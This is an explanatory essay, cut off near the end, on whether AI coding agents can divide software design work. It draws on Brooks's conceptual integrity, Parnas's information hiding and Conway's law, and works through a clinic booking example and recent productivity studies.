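# Can software architecture be divided among AI agents? Conceptual integrity, information hiding and Conway's law

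## What does it mean to divide design work among AI tasks?

Software architecture is the set of decisions about what a program's parts are, what each part does and how the parts fit together. Most large programs are too much work for one programmer, so teams split the job, and since the 1960s software engineers have argued over how to do that so the parts still fit together. AI systems that write code have reopened the argument. A company can set many of them to work at once, but someone still has to decide what each one should build. It is an open question whether those decisions can also be divided, so that no single person or AI system holds the whole design.

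Implementation is the work of making one part do what the architecture specifies. Frederick Brooks, who ran the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, illustrated the difference with an example from his colleague Gerrit Blaauw in *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, a chapter of *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). The architecture of a clock is its face, its hands and its winding knob. A child who has learned these can tell the time from a wristwatch or a church tower. Whatever drives the hands is implementation, and a clockmaker can change it without the child having to learn anything new. Brooks used "architecture" fairly narrowly, to mean the full description of what the user sees. Engineers now usually include the internal structure too. This wider sense is more useful for dividing work, because two builders can agree completely about what the user sees and still disagree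 about what passes between their parts. The architect is the person, small group or AI system that makes these decisions and keeps the whole design in view.

A module is a part of the system that one worker or team takes on as a unit. Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, called it a "responsibility assignment", so a module is a piece of work as well as a piece of code. An interface is everything the builder of one module may assume about another. A specification is the written statement of what a part must do, which its builder receives before starting. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one module forces changes in others.

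An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a file editor and a test runner. It makes a change, checks the result and continues from there. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* also describes how a central model, called the orchestrator, can break a task down, delegate the pieces to worker models and combine their results.

Every model has a context window, the amount of text it can take into account at once. Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, ran the model Claude Opus 4.8 with a window of one million tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). At roughly ten tokens per line, that is about 100,000 lines of code. Many programs are longer. The programmer Wes McKinney, in an essay that O'Reilly republished, mentions one, Positron, that has more than a million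 lines. For some systems, then, an agent cannot read everything at once and must form its view of the whole from summaries or by reading one part after another.

### The proposal

When a project is too big or too hard to hand over all at once, a person or a lead agent splits it into short tasks. Each task comes with a specification and a way to check the result, usually automated tests. AI agents carry out the tasks, often at the same time, and the pieces are then combined into the finished system.

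In September 2025, GitHub released Spec Kit, a toolkit for working roughly this way. Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Open Sources Kit for Spec-Driven AI Development* (2025) describes four phases with a checkpoint after each. First, the user describes the goals, and an agent drafts a detailed specification. The user then states the architecture and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan. Next, the agent breaks the plan into small tasks. Finally, it carries them out while the user checks the results. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* says each task should be something one can implement and test in isolation, so that the agent can check its own work. The user and the agent therefore settle the architecture together before any task exists.

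The orchestrator arrangement leaves more decisions to the machine, because the orchestrator chooses the subtasks while the work is under way. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrator-workers*, each worker receives the original task, a description of its own subtask and any further context that the orchestrator supplies. A worker has information about other workers' choices only if the orchestrator includes it in that context.

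Code suits this treatment better than most kinds of work because automated tests can check so much of it. But Anthropic says human review remains crucial for ensuring that a solution fits the system's broader requirements, which a test of one piece tends to leave out.

The proposal also attracts people concerned with AI safety, because a short task with a written specification is easier to judge than a long, open-ended goal. If an agent spends an hour converting records to a new format, a reviewer can check the records. If it spends three months on "build us a better hospital system", the reviewer may have no good way to tell whether the result is sound or does something nobody asked for. Researchers call this problem scalable oversight, which *AGISF Week 4*, a set of course notes, describes as giving feedback on tasks too complex for a human to understand fully. One response is to train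 an AI system to split up the tasks. *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks* describes a project in which a weaker model does the subtasks and a human, or a model of about human level, can judge them. One of the project's central questions is whether alignment on the subtasks carries over to the whole. *Thoughts on process-based supervision*, an essay on the related idea of judging an AI by the steps it takes, suggests that a powerful AI supervised this way might be unable to do anything significant.

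### A booking system in two halves

Suppose a clinic in New York wants an online booking system, and an orchestrator splits the work between two agents. The first agent builds the part that takes and stores bookings. The second builds the part that handles no-shows, which frees a slot if the patient has not checked in fifteen minutes after the appointment starts. The specification requires a start time for every booking but does not define its time zone.

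The first agent's code stores appointment times in the clinic's local time. The second agent's code reads every stored time as universal time (UTC), the reference from which time zones are offset. In January, New York is five hours behind UTC. A patient books an appointment there for three in the afternoon, and the first agent's code stores 15:00. At 10:15 that morning in New York, it is 15:15 UTC, so the second agent's code treats the patient as fifteen minutes late and frees the slot. Somebody else books it, and at three o'clock two patients arrive for the same appointment.

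Both agents had tested their work, and both sets of tests pass. The first agent's tests make a booking for 15:00, read it back and confirm that the screen shows 15:00. The second agent's tests create a sample booking at 15:00 and confirm that the slot is still taken when the clock is set to 15:10 UTC and free when it is set to 15:16. Each agent made up its sample data using its own convention, so neither set of tests could have exposed the mismatch. Running the two parts together would expose it, but not in a London clinic in winter, when local time is the same as UTC. There, the system would work correctly until the clocks changed in March.

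Neither agent broke its instructions. Either local time or universal time would have worked for one clinic if used throughout, except that local time repeats an hour each autumn. But the project had no decision about which to use, and that decision belongs to neither the booking part nor the no-show part. Parnas called decisions that affect more than one module "system level" and counted them among the things a team must settle before separate work on the modules can begin.

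The example is realistic, up to a point. *It's About Time* (Tiwari, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examined 151 date and time bugs in open-source Python programs and found that time-zone mistakes were the most common contributing factor. But most of the bugs were inside a single function, where a careful reader of one module could have found them. A clash between two modules that are each correct on their own is probably rarer, and reading one module carefully does not reveal it. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter to a similar clash, over units of measurement rather than time zones. One team worked in US customary units and another in metric, according to Softpanorama's *Conway law*, and NASA's Edward Weiler blamed the loss on the checks that should have caught the error rather than on the error itself.

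AI agents produce the same failure under controlled conditions. Mediratta and colleagues gave two agents separate requests that touched the same code. In 53% of the failures on tasks that required the agents' parts to share an interface, the two halves merged without trouble but disagreed on a name, how to call a function or the shape of the data. The researchers deliberately selected tasks that neither agent's half could satisfy alone, so the figure doesn't show how often such clashes occur in ordinary work. The experiment is also a harder case than the proposal, because no orchestrator had planned the split. But *An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) reports a similar problem in teams of agents that build a program from scratch, where one agent that breaks an agreed interface can make another agent's correct work useless.

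One remedy is to test the whole system as a user would. That would have caught the problem at the clinic in New York, but agents do not reliably test this way. In 75.3% of the failed runs that *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) examined, the agent had either left out a relevant check along the user's path or checked a helper or stand-in instead. Testing the whole system also takes a lot of work. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of agents.

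The other remedy is to write the missing rule down. *ev-flow* (2026) describes a program that generates artificial charging records for electric cars. Its rule is to store every time in UTC and stop with an error if someone asks for a local time that occurs twice or not at all. One line in the specification would have done the same for the clinic. But it is hard to know beforehand which line to write, because two agents might interpret hundreds of things differently. *The Specification Gap* (2026) points out that agents that cannot see each other's code have only the specification to go on. Each agent therefore decides alone on anything the specification's writer did not think of.

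### Three questions that are easily confused

"Can AI agents divide up a software project?" sounds like one question, but it contains at least three, and the answers could differ.

The easiest question is whether agents can divide the implementation. In the clinic example, somebody has already decided that the system has a booking part and a no-show part, and that all times are in UTC, so separate agents can surely build the two parts. For other systems, it depends on the coupling between the parts and on how much of the interface the architect managed to write down.

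Whether agents can also share the work of deciding how to divide a system is a separate question. Somebody chose to make the no-show check a separate part, and somebody should have chosen a time convention. An orchestrator makes these choices with the whole task in front of it, so this arrangement divides the implementation but not the architecture. If the architecture were divided too, one agent would design the storage and another the rules for appointments, and decisions that concern both would have to be made through a process that neither oversees. McKinney warns that separate agent sessions may produce contradictory plans, which humans then have to reconcile. If so, the humans are still the architects, but they make their decisions later and with fewer options. There are still reasons to divide the architecture. A central planner has to take in every request, and Mediratta and colleagues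 argue that once thousands of people are sending requests about the same code, the planner becomes a bottleneck and a single point of failure. The system may also be too long for any one context window.

A final question is whether someone must understand the whole design after the system is built. Suppose the clinic opens a branch in Chicago a year later and wants to send out reminders. Whoever adds them needs to know how the system stores times and that the no-show part relies on this. A person may have to remember such things, or it may be enough to have a document, a good set of tests, or an agent that rereads the code each time. A design could need one architect at the start and nobody later. It is also possible that several agents might negotiate a workable design, which then decays because none of them keeps track of it.

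Success at one of these does not establish success at the others. If a company announces that a hundred agents built a large program in a week, that is evidence about dividing implementation. It is no evidence about dividing architecture if an engineer drew up the list of modules first, and it is little evidence about keeping the design intact afterwards if nobody has yet had to change the program.

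Three arguments from 1968 to 1975 still shape how this question is discussed. Brooks held that a system can have what he called conceptual integrity only if its design comes from one mind, or from a very few minds in agreement. Parnas proposed dividing systems by information hiding, so that each module conceals from the others a design decision that is likely to change. Melvin Conway argued in *How Do Committees Invent?* (1968) that organisations produce designs that copy their own communication structures, which raises the question of what sort of design a group of agents would produce if they never communicated.

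## Why did Brooks say a design should come from one mind?

In Brooks's terms, a system has conceptual integrity when it reflects one consistent set of design ideas. Someone who has learned to delete a paragraph in such a system can guess how to delete a picture. Brooks thought conceptual integrity mattered more than anything else in system design. In *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design*, he argued that a team should leave out even a good idea if it does not fit the system's basic concepts, and that if many important ideas don't fit, the team should scrap the system and start again from different concepts.

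Brooks argued that a programming system exists to make a computer easier to use. A new feature makes some job quicker for the people who need it, but it also gives users more to learn, remember and look up in the manual. The system becomes easier to use only if the time saved exceeds the time lost. Brooks therefore thought a design should aim for a high ratio of function to conceptual complexity. In his view, IBM's OS/360 and the time-sharing system for the PDP-10 computer each reached only half of that goal. The builders of OS/360 were proud of how much it did, while those of the PDP-10 system were proud of how few concepts it had.

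Having few concepts is not enough either. The programming language Algol 68 had few concepts, but programmers had to combine them in unexpected ways to express ordinary things, so they also had to learn how the concepts were combined in practice. Brooks concluded that every part of a system must follow the same philosophy and strike the same balance between competing aims.

Brooks extended this claim about the product to its makers in a single sentence, saying that the design must come from one mind or from a very few minds that agree. He gave little argument for this step in 1975 but more in *The Design of Design* (Brooks, 2010). A design contains many small choices, and a designer working alone tends to make the same choice whenever the same question comes up, without thinking about it. Several designers have different habits, so they must notice each choice and discuss it. Brooks added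 that if one architect can't master a user interface, one user can't either.

### Few architects, many builders

Large systems take more work than a few people can do. Brooks (1975), in *The Surgical Team*, estimated that OS/360 took about 5,000 man-years. He imagined giving the job to ten excellent programmers, each seven times as productive as a mediocre one, and assumed that working in a small team made them seven times faster again. The job would still take 5,000 / (10 × 7 × 7), or about ten years, and the product might be obsolete by then.

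His main remedy was to separate architecture from implementation. A few architects write the manual, which describes everything the user sees and nothing else, and many implementers decide how to build what it describes. IBM used a single architecture for about nine models of its System/360 computer, which differed a great deal inside. Brooks recalled that the ideas in the System/360 manual came from about ten people, but only two of them wrote it. Writing a manual raises many questions that are too small for a full debate but still need consistent answers, such as how each operation should set the "condition code", a small field that records its result.

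Under this scheme many people can contribute ideas, but only a few have the final say. Brooks accepted that this was an aristocracy and saw no need to apologise for it. He also thought implementers did equally creative work, and did it better once somebody else had settled the architecture. For example, a group at Cornell that built a compiler for the language PL/I decided to leave the language unchanged, because debates about improving it would have taken all their effort.

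Brooks, however, used "architecture" to mean what the user sees, so he left module boundaries to the implementers, who could start designing them before the specification was finished. His argument from ease of use therefore doesn't directly cover how a program is divided internally, which is most of what matters when the pieces go to AI agents. A patient using the clinic's booking system, for example, never sees the boundary between the booking part and the no-show part. A case for one mind controlling the internal design has to rest mainly on the effort of building and changing the system.

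His other remedy does apply to the inside of the program. The computer scientist Harlan Mills had proposed organising programmers like a surgical team, with one person operating and the rest assisting. The "surgeon" writes the specification and designs, codes, tests and documents the program. A less experienced "copilot" knows all the code and discusses the design, but the surgeon doesn't have to take the copilot's advice. The other eight members are an administrator, an editor, two secretaries, a records clerk, a toolsmith, a tester and a "language lawyer", who knows the fine points of the programming language. The surgeon can settle design questions alone, whereas two programmers of equal rank would divide the work and have to bargain over things like whose memory to use for a buffer.

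With 20 surgical teams, 200 people could work on a system and only the 20 surgeons would need to coordinate. But each surgeon designs only one piece, and Brooks said the whole system would still need an architect to design it from the top down. He also offered little evidence for surgical teams, citing a single small-scale test with "phenomenally good results".

### Ten architects or 150 implementers

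Brooks's main evidence is a decision he got wrong himself. The schedule for OS/360 allowed seven months to write the external specification. The manager of architecture had ten good people and said they could write it properly in ten months. The manager of the control program, the core of the operating system, had 150 people and said they could write it on time, with the architects coordinating. He added that his people would otherwise have nothing to do for ten months. The architecture manager replied that the larger group would also be three months late and that its work would be much worse.

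Brooks gave the job to the 150. He wrote in *Aristocracy, Democracy, and System Design* that the architecture manager had been right on both counts. The lack of conceptual integrity also made the system far more costly to build and change, and Brooks estimated that it added a year to debugging.

If the architects' estimate was sound, the extra 140 people saved no time. But the ten architects never got to test their estimate of ten months, and software projects often overrun such estimates. The extra year of debugging is Brooks's own estimate. The groups also differed in role as well as size, one being architects and the other implementers, so perhaps ten implementers would have done just as badly.

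Brooks had a second explanation for some of the same flaws. He thought that designers put into their second system all the embellishments they had held back from their first, and OS/360 was the second system for most of its designers. For example, it permanently used 26 bytes of memory to handle 31 December correctly in leap years. Both explanations could be true, but it is hard to say how much of the damage each caused.

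Brooks contrasted OS/360 with two successes, the System/360 hardware and IBM's earlier Stretch computer, where the company had kept architecture and implementation separate. Stretch supports his case less than he suggested, because separating the two jobs evidently does not guarantee a good design. Brooks himself quoted a review by the computer scientist Christopher Strachey, who found Stretch immensely ingenious but also "crude, wasteful, and inelegant".

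### What collaboration is good for

By 2010 Brooks accepted that most modern products are too complex, or needed too urgently, for one person to design. He still thought that collaboration added work which its admirers overlooked. Everyone who joins a project must first learn what it is for. If learning takes each person *l* months and designing takes *d* months of work, one person does *l* + *d* months of work, and *n* people do at least *nl* + *d* in total. With two months of learning and ten of designing, one designer does 12 months of work and five designers do at least 20. The five may still finish much sooner, but someone must also define the interfaces between their parts, settle disagreements about what those interfaces mean, and check that the parts fit.

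Brooks recommended collaboration at the beginning and end of a design. Several people interviewing users will ask different questions and notice different things. In a review, people from other trades catch what the designers missed. At the Electric Boat shipyard, an engineer specified a half-cylinder storage tank made of about 20 pieces, and a foreman suggested rolling one cylinder, cutting it in half and putting a flat plate on top. Between those stages, once the team has chosen a basic theme, Brooks wanted a chief designer to produce the design with the team's support. He made an exception for pairs, who he thought could do even this part better than one person.

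Brooks once reviewed IBM's plans for a successor to System/360. One architect after another explained a part of the design to him, and each part was full of good ideas. When he asked to speak to the architect who understood the whole design, he learned that there wasn't one. He decided then that the project was doomed, and he took the 800-page user manual as confirmation. IBM did cancel it, though a project of that size can fail for many reasons.

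Yet Brooks also wrote that a major system needs a whole team of architects, and that even architecture work "must be partitioned, controlled, and hence reintegrated". In every design team he had seen, each part had one owner, who worked out a proposal alone and then brought it to the others. If one person designs a tanker's air ducts and another its steam pipes, some procedure must stop them from using the same space. Brooks accepted that people can divide architecture, as long as a chief architect with a clear vision of the system has authority over the result.

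### One mind, or only agreement?

If Brooks's argument works, it shows that one mind is enough to give a system integrity, but not that one mind is necessary. His wording allows for several minds if they are few and agree. For the stronger conclusion, he needs to show that larger groups cannot agree on so many small choices with a reasonable amount of effort. That may well be true of 150 programmers in the 1960s, but the effort needed could differ for another group with other tools.

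Some of Brooks's own examples suggest that agreement among many people can keep a design unified. He opened his chapter on conceptual integrity with the cathedral at Reims, which has an unusually unified design although eight generations built it. Its guidebook credits the general plan to Jean d'Orbais, who must have been dead for most of the construction. The cathedral's unity therefore also depended on later builders, who largely kept to his plan and were willing to give up their own ideas for it.

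System/360 is a closer parallel to software. When an early design proved too expensive for the smaller machines, the architects split into 13 small teams, which competed to sketch a new one under fixed rules. Brooks judged the competition and found the two best designs surprisingly alike, although their teams had not communicated. Working under the same constraints had led them to agree on most things. But one design used a 6-bit byte and the other an 8-bit byte, and this led to the longest debate of the design process. As with the clinic's time zones, somebody had to choose for everyone.

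Brooks argued that design by negotiation produces bloat because no one in a group of equals dares to reject anyone else's suggestion. This objection applies only to groups that can't reject suggestions. The software architect Eoin Woods told Brooks about teams that had worked out their designs through argument and kept them coherent, because they settled on one or two strong concepts and based every other decision on them. Even in those teams, a "benign dictator" sometimes made the final decision.

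In *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years*, Brooks (1995) conceded that Parnas had been right about information hiding and praised companies that moved power down to their teams. At Microsoft, a team of 30 to 40 people owned its set of features, its schedule and its way of working, and settled its own disputes. This is hard to reconcile with a single architect, unless someone above the teams still decides how the features fit together.

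Experiments have not settled the matter. Researchers at Delft gave the same design problem to one person and to a team of three and recorded both on video. One analyst, Gabriela Goldschmidt, found almost no difference in how they brought their work to completion. But one individual and one team are far too few to generalise from, and her finding was about how they worked, not how coherent their designs were.

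### Unix and Linux

The best-known challenge to Brooks came from open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change. In *The Cathedral and the Bazaar*, Raymond (1997) wrote that he had once held a view like Brooks's, that operating systems needed to be built like cathedrals, by individual wizards or small bands working in isolation. Then he came across Linux, an operating system that several thousand part-time programmers around the world were writing over the Internet. The project seemed to him like a bazaar full of "differing agendas and approaches", yet the system was stable and kept improving. He ran his own project, the mail program fetchmail, the same way, and it succeeded.

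The usual reply is that someone still controls what goes into a bazaar of this kind. Anybody can submit a change to Linux, but Linus Torvalds has the final say on what enters the official kernel, the core of the system, and maintainers responsible for particular parts turn down many changes before they reach him. Torvalds also wrote the first version and modelled it on Unix, so contributors did not have to invent the basic design. Raymond was likewise in charge of Fetchmail. On this account, open source resembles what Brooks recommended, with ideas from many people and decisions by a few. According to a set of course notes also called *The Cathedral and The Bazaar*, Raymond credited Torvalds with the method's success, though the notes suggest that the Internet may deserve the credit more.

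The reply is right about who decides, but it supports only part of Brooks's claim. A maintainer who refuses a change has to recognise that it doesn't fit the existing design, but need not have created that design. The Linux kernel also has tens of millions of lines of code, far more than one person can know in detail. Linux is therefore good evidence that many people can extend a design coherently if a hierarchy of maintainers can refuse changes that don't fit, but it does little to show that a crowd could create one.

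If maintainers hold such a system together by refusing changes, it can absorb only as many changes as they can review. AI agents strain that capacity. McKinney complains that open-source projects are overwhelmed by well-meant contributions of 3,000 lines each, sometimes from people who have not fully read the code they are submitting.

Unix began with two programmers at AT&T's Bell Labs, Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie, which fits Brooks's rule. Universities and rival manufacturers then changed it in many directions. A long-time user of FreeBSD, one of its descendants, argued in Communications of the ACM that this later history proves Brooks right. In his view, Unix began to fragment in the early 1990s, when AT&T spun it off and left it without its architects. To build the web browser Firefox on FreeBSD, he first needed 122 other packages. One common build tool searched his machine for a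 Fortran compiler under 26 different names, although he had none installed and Firefox didn't need one.

His dates do not quite fit his argument. In the same essay, he describes very different versions of Unix in the 1980s, before the architects left, and remarks that today's versions would look identical to someone from 1980. The versions diverged while Unix still had its architects and grew more alike after they left, probably in part because of POSIX, a standard that a committee wrote. Someone browsing the web with Firefox also never sees those 122 packages, so they hardly count by Brooks's test of what the user has to learn, though they do make a good deal of work for whoever has to build and maintain the system. The essay shows how much duplication and dead code can collect between projects that nobody coordinates, which is a narrower point than the need for a single mind.

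### Can anyone measure conceptual integrity?

Brooks's ratio of function to conceptual complexity has no units. Counting features and manual pages, or timing how long new users take to learn the system, would measure the ease of use that integrity is supposed to produce. To test whether integrity depends on a design coming from one mind, someone would have to rate the integrity of many systems separately and then compare those ratings with the number of people who designed each one.

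Brooks never offered evidence of that kind. In the first preface to *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he called the book "essentially a personal view", and twenty years later he was struck by how few of its propositions anyone had proved or disproved. Even so, lecture slides by Anderson (2000), in *Foundations of Software Engineering*, quote him from 1995 as "more convinced than ever". According to Softpanorama, after teaching a software engineering course more than 20 times, he came to insist that even student teams of four appoint a separate architect.

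His claim therefore rests on a handful of IBM projects, his teaching and a selection of admired works from other fields. The selection is questionable, since he listed Homer among the single minds behind great works, and scholars have argued for centuries about whether Homer was one person. Brooks also cited two authors who hold that teamwork has always been the norm, and left readers to judge for themselves. All this is decent evidence that a design can go badly wrong when many people share it, but little evidence that this must happen.

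Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, has tried to make the idea more exact by looking at the concepts a user has to learn. In *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, Jackson (2026) defines a concept as an aspect of what the software does that makes sense alone, serves a definite purpose and does not mix in other aspects. A restaurant website might have one concept for reserving tables, one for tracking which tables are available and one for reviews. Many concepts also work in more than one application.

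A design can then go wrong in two ways visible in the code. "Conflation" means one module serves several purposes, as when a "user" module holds a person's password, telephone number and profile picture. "Fragmentation" means one purpose is spread over several modules. In one program Jackson examined, marking an article as a favourite involved both the user module, which kept the list of favourites, and the article module, which kept the count.

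One could count such faults, which isn't possible with Brooks's definition, but people would still have to agree on what counts as one purpose. A system could also pass the test and still lack integrity in Brooks's sense. If cancelling a reservation takes effect at once while deleting a review requires three confirmations, each concept may be free of these faults, but learning the first doesn't help the user with the second.

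Jackson has also tried the approach with AI. In one attempt, a language model wrote specifications and code for all the concepts in a standard test application for publishing articles. The rules that connect the concepts took repeated attempts. For the restaurant, such a rule would require the system to mark a table as unavailable when someone reserves it. Jackson's explanation is that the concepts are familiar from many other programs, while the connecting rules are specific to this one. The trial shows a model having more trouble with the connections than with the parts, but it does not show that his method is better, because he reports no comparison with code organised in the ordinary way.

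## How much time can dividing and automating the work save?

People usually divide a program among many agents to finish sooner. Brooks made two simple arithmetic arguments about how much time a project can save, one about adding workers and one about giving them better tools.

### Adding workers

In *The Mythical Man-Month*, Brooks wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, which is now called Brooks's law. He admitted that he was oversimplifying outrageously. Ten people can pick a field of cotton in about a tenth of the time one person needs because they don't have to talk to each other, but programmers do. If each of *n* workers must coordinate with every other, the team has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 communication channels, one for each pair. If one worker acts as coordinator and the others talk only to that person, there are *n* − 1 channels.

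| People | Channels if every pair talks | Channels through one coordinator |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 3 |
| 16 | 120 | 15 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 99 |

According to the entry for *Brooks's Law* in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, the expected gain from splitting work among programmers grows in proportion to their number, while the effort of coordinating and merging their work grows with the square of that number.

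Suppose a job needs 1,600 hours of programming and every pair of workers needs four hours of discussion. Four workers each spend 400 hours programming and 12 talking, so they finish in 412 hours. Sixteen workers finish in 160. A hundred workers each spend 16 hours programming and 396 talking, so they take as long as the team of four. The fastest team has 20 workers and takes 156 hours.

A coordinator who does no programming could get the job done in 84 hours with 20 builders. But adding many more builders would make it slower. With 99, each builder would need only about 20 hours, including four with the coordinator, but the coordinator would spend 396 hours in those conversations.

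The coordinator can save time by writing the answers down once for everybody, as the System/360 architects did in their manual. An orchestrator can send the same text to 99 agents as easily as to one. Reading what they send back is harder, because a thousand lines of code from each of 99 agents would nearly fill a context window of a million tokens.

Adding people late takes time for training as well as discussion. Brooks imagined three people with a 12-man-month job due in four months. They take two months to finish the work planned for the first. If the other estimates are right, nine man-months of work remain, so the manager adds two people to meet the deadline. One of the original three spends the third month training them, leaving two to do the work. At the end of that month, seven man-months remain, but five people can do only five in the month left, so they miss the deadline.

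But the five would not necessarily finish later than the original three, who would have needed until the end of the fifth month. Five trained people can do seven man-months of work in 1.4 months, so they finish sooner unless dividing the job again and testing it more heavily takes at least another three man-months. Brooks gave no figure for that extra work. He left the calculation for a worse case, in which the whole plan was too optimistic, "as an exercise for the reader" (quoted in Effectiviology's *Brooks' Law*). In the 1995 edition he reported a simulation by Tarek Abdel-Hamid and Stuart Madnick in which adding people always made a late project more expensive but did not always make it later.

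Agents reduce some of this overhead. A new agent doesn't take up a month of a colleague's time, though it has to read the relevant code whenever it starts fresh. Somebody still has to divide the work again and test the result. The channel count is also a worst case, since two workers whose parts are largely unrelated may never need to talk.

### Essence and accident

In *No Silver Bullet*, Brooks (1986) predicted that no single development in technology or management would bring a tenfold improvement in productivity, reliability or simplicity within a decade. He divided the difficulties of software into essence and accident. Essential difficulty comes from the problem itself, from working out what the data are, how they relate and what the program must do with them. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools programmers use to express a solution. At the clinic, deciding when a patient counts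 as a no-show is essential work, while finding the missing bracket that stops the program from running is accidental.

Brooks thought four properties of software were essential:

- **Complexity.** No two parts of a program are alike, because a programmer who notices two similar parts turns them into one. A larger program therefore contains more different things, and the complexity of the whole grows faster than its size. This makes an overview hard to keep, and conceptual integrity suffers.
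- **Conformity.** Software has to fit rules and systems that other people designed, often arbitrarily. The clinic's program must cope with daylight saving time, however much simpler it would be without it.
- **Changeability.** People who like a program find new uses for it, and a successful program outlives the machine its authors wrote it for. Its owners have to keep changing it.
- **Invisibility.** A floor plan can reveal at a glance that a room has no door. Software has no shape of this kind. One diagram can trace the flow of data and another the order of events, but laying them on top of each other does not give a clear picture.

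Brooks thought the great advances of the past had removed accidental difficulty. Most observers credited high-level programming languages with at least a fivefold gain in productivity, because programmers no longer had to think about bits and registers. But such gains are limited by how much of the effort is accidental. Suppose a share *a* of the effort is accidental and a tool removes all of it. A one-month job then takes 1 − *a* months, so the speed-up is 1/(1 − *a*). If *a* is 0.5, work goes twice as fast. For a tenfold gain, *a* has to be 0.9. If the tool only makes the accidental part ten times as fast, the speed-up with *a* at 0.5 is 1/(0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8.

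The time saved therefore depends on *a*, which nobody had measured. Brooks (1995), in *"No Silver Bullet" Refined*, put it at about half or less. He said this was only his opinion and that measurement could in principle settle the question, but he noted that nobody who had written about it claimed *a* was as high as nine-tenths.

Brooks disagreed with the many people who expected artificial intelligence to bring the tenfold gain: "The hard thing about building software is deciding what to say, not saying it." The most advanced AI of the time was the expert system, a program that applies rules collected from human experts. He thought such systems could suggest tests or likely causes of a bug, and so pass on the experience of the best programmers to beginners. He was more doubtful about generating a whole program from a statement of the problem. This worked for sorting and some differential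 equations, where a few parameters describe the problem and experts already know which method suits which case, but he found it hard to imagine extending it to ordinary software.

Language models now write ordinary programs from descriptions in plain English, so Brooks underestimated what was possible. His bound could still hold, though, because somebody has to decide what to put in the descriptions.

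Brooks placed more hope in buying software instead of building it, trying out prototypes, growing programs gradually, and finding great designers. He claimed that the best designers produce faster, smaller and simpler structures with less effort, and that the gap between them and average designers is nearly tenfold. As evidence, he contrasted systems with passionate fans, such as Unix, Pascal and Fortran, which he credited to one or a few minds, with Cobol, PL/I and MS-DOS. MS-DOS doesn't fit this contrast well, since it grew out of a system written by a single programmer, Tim Paterson.

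Still, the factor of ten casts doubt on Brooks's own bound, because if a great designer can solve the same problem with far less effort than an average one, the essential part of the work is not fixed.

### If the tool can also design

The main objection to applying the bound to current AI is that a language model can also help with the essential part of the work, which the formula leaves out by counting only gains in the accidental part. For example, a model can propose a way to divide a system, compare it with another, or point out that a specification does not define its time zone. If a tool removes the accidental part and also makes the essential part *d* times as fast, the speed-up is *d*/(1 − *a*). With *a* at 0.5, the whole job becomes four times as fast when *d* is 2 and ten times as fast when *d* is 5.

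One reply on Brooks's behalf is that someone still has to decide whether to accept a proposal. He thought clients could not fully specify a modern program until they had tried some versions of it. The clinic's staff may discover that fifteen minutes is too strict only after the system has given away the slot of a patient who was stuck in the lift. A model can't predict this problem if the staff don't know about it, but it can build them a version to try much sooner, and Brooks counted prototyping as an attack on the essence. So *d* is probably greater than one, at least for some projects. Two large studies from 2026 bear on how much greater it is, but they don't settle the question.

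### More code, but few more releases

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because developers from the same year might have been using AI without the researchers knowing. They compared how the two developers' activity changed over about 30 weeks.

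They most often measured commits, the batches of changes that developers record as they work. Autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types, raised commits by 36%. Agents that work under the developer's supervision added 109%, and agents that work alone added 34%, for a total of about 180%. Releases, the numbered versions that developers publish, rose by only 30%.

These totals do not cover the same tools. The 30% rise in releases consists of 10% from autocomplete and 20% from supervised agents. It excludes autonomous agents, which cannot publish a release themselves. Without those agents, commits rose by 145%, still almost five times the increase in releases. The release figure also comes from a minority of the developers, because the method required at least one release in the weeks before adoption. Commits may have risen partly because people adopt tools when they are busy.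 Developers who adopted Docker, for example, which is not an AI tool, made 23% more commits in the long run. Everyone in the study had adopted their AI tool by the end of 2025, so we can learn little about newer models from these figures.

Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to bottlenecks. In their model of software production, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with effort such as reviewing, and extra code is of little use if that effort stays the same. In a special case of the model, the maximum gain is 1/(1 − *s*), where *s* is the share of spending on the automated tasks. This has the same form as Brooks's bound. The values that best fit the autocomplete data imply a stricter limit. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by only about 9% if people put no more effort into the later stages. Supervised agents did better than that, which suggests that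 they help with more than writing code. This lends some support to the objection to Brooks, though the later stages are not the same as design.

Putting the 30% into Brooks's formula does not reliably show how much of the work was accidental. The result would be 23%, since 1/(1 − 0.23) is about 1.3, but this assumes that every release contains the same amount of work. A developer can put twice as many features into each release and publish no more often. Turning commits into a release takes design, review, testing and a judgement that users want a new version, and the GitHub data cannot separate these.

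The number of people using new apps doesn't show how long the apps took to design, because it also depends on demand. By April 2026 about 100,000 new apps a month were appearing in Apple's App Store, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly level between 2024 and 2025. The extra apps may be worse, or people may have no time for more apps.

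### A company that tried to double its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review more closely, using the internal records of a software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that others can review before it becomes part of the program. The records covered 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The developers had started using AI in different months, so the researchers could compare each one's output before and after, and account for other changes at the company by looking at colleagues whose AI use had not changed.

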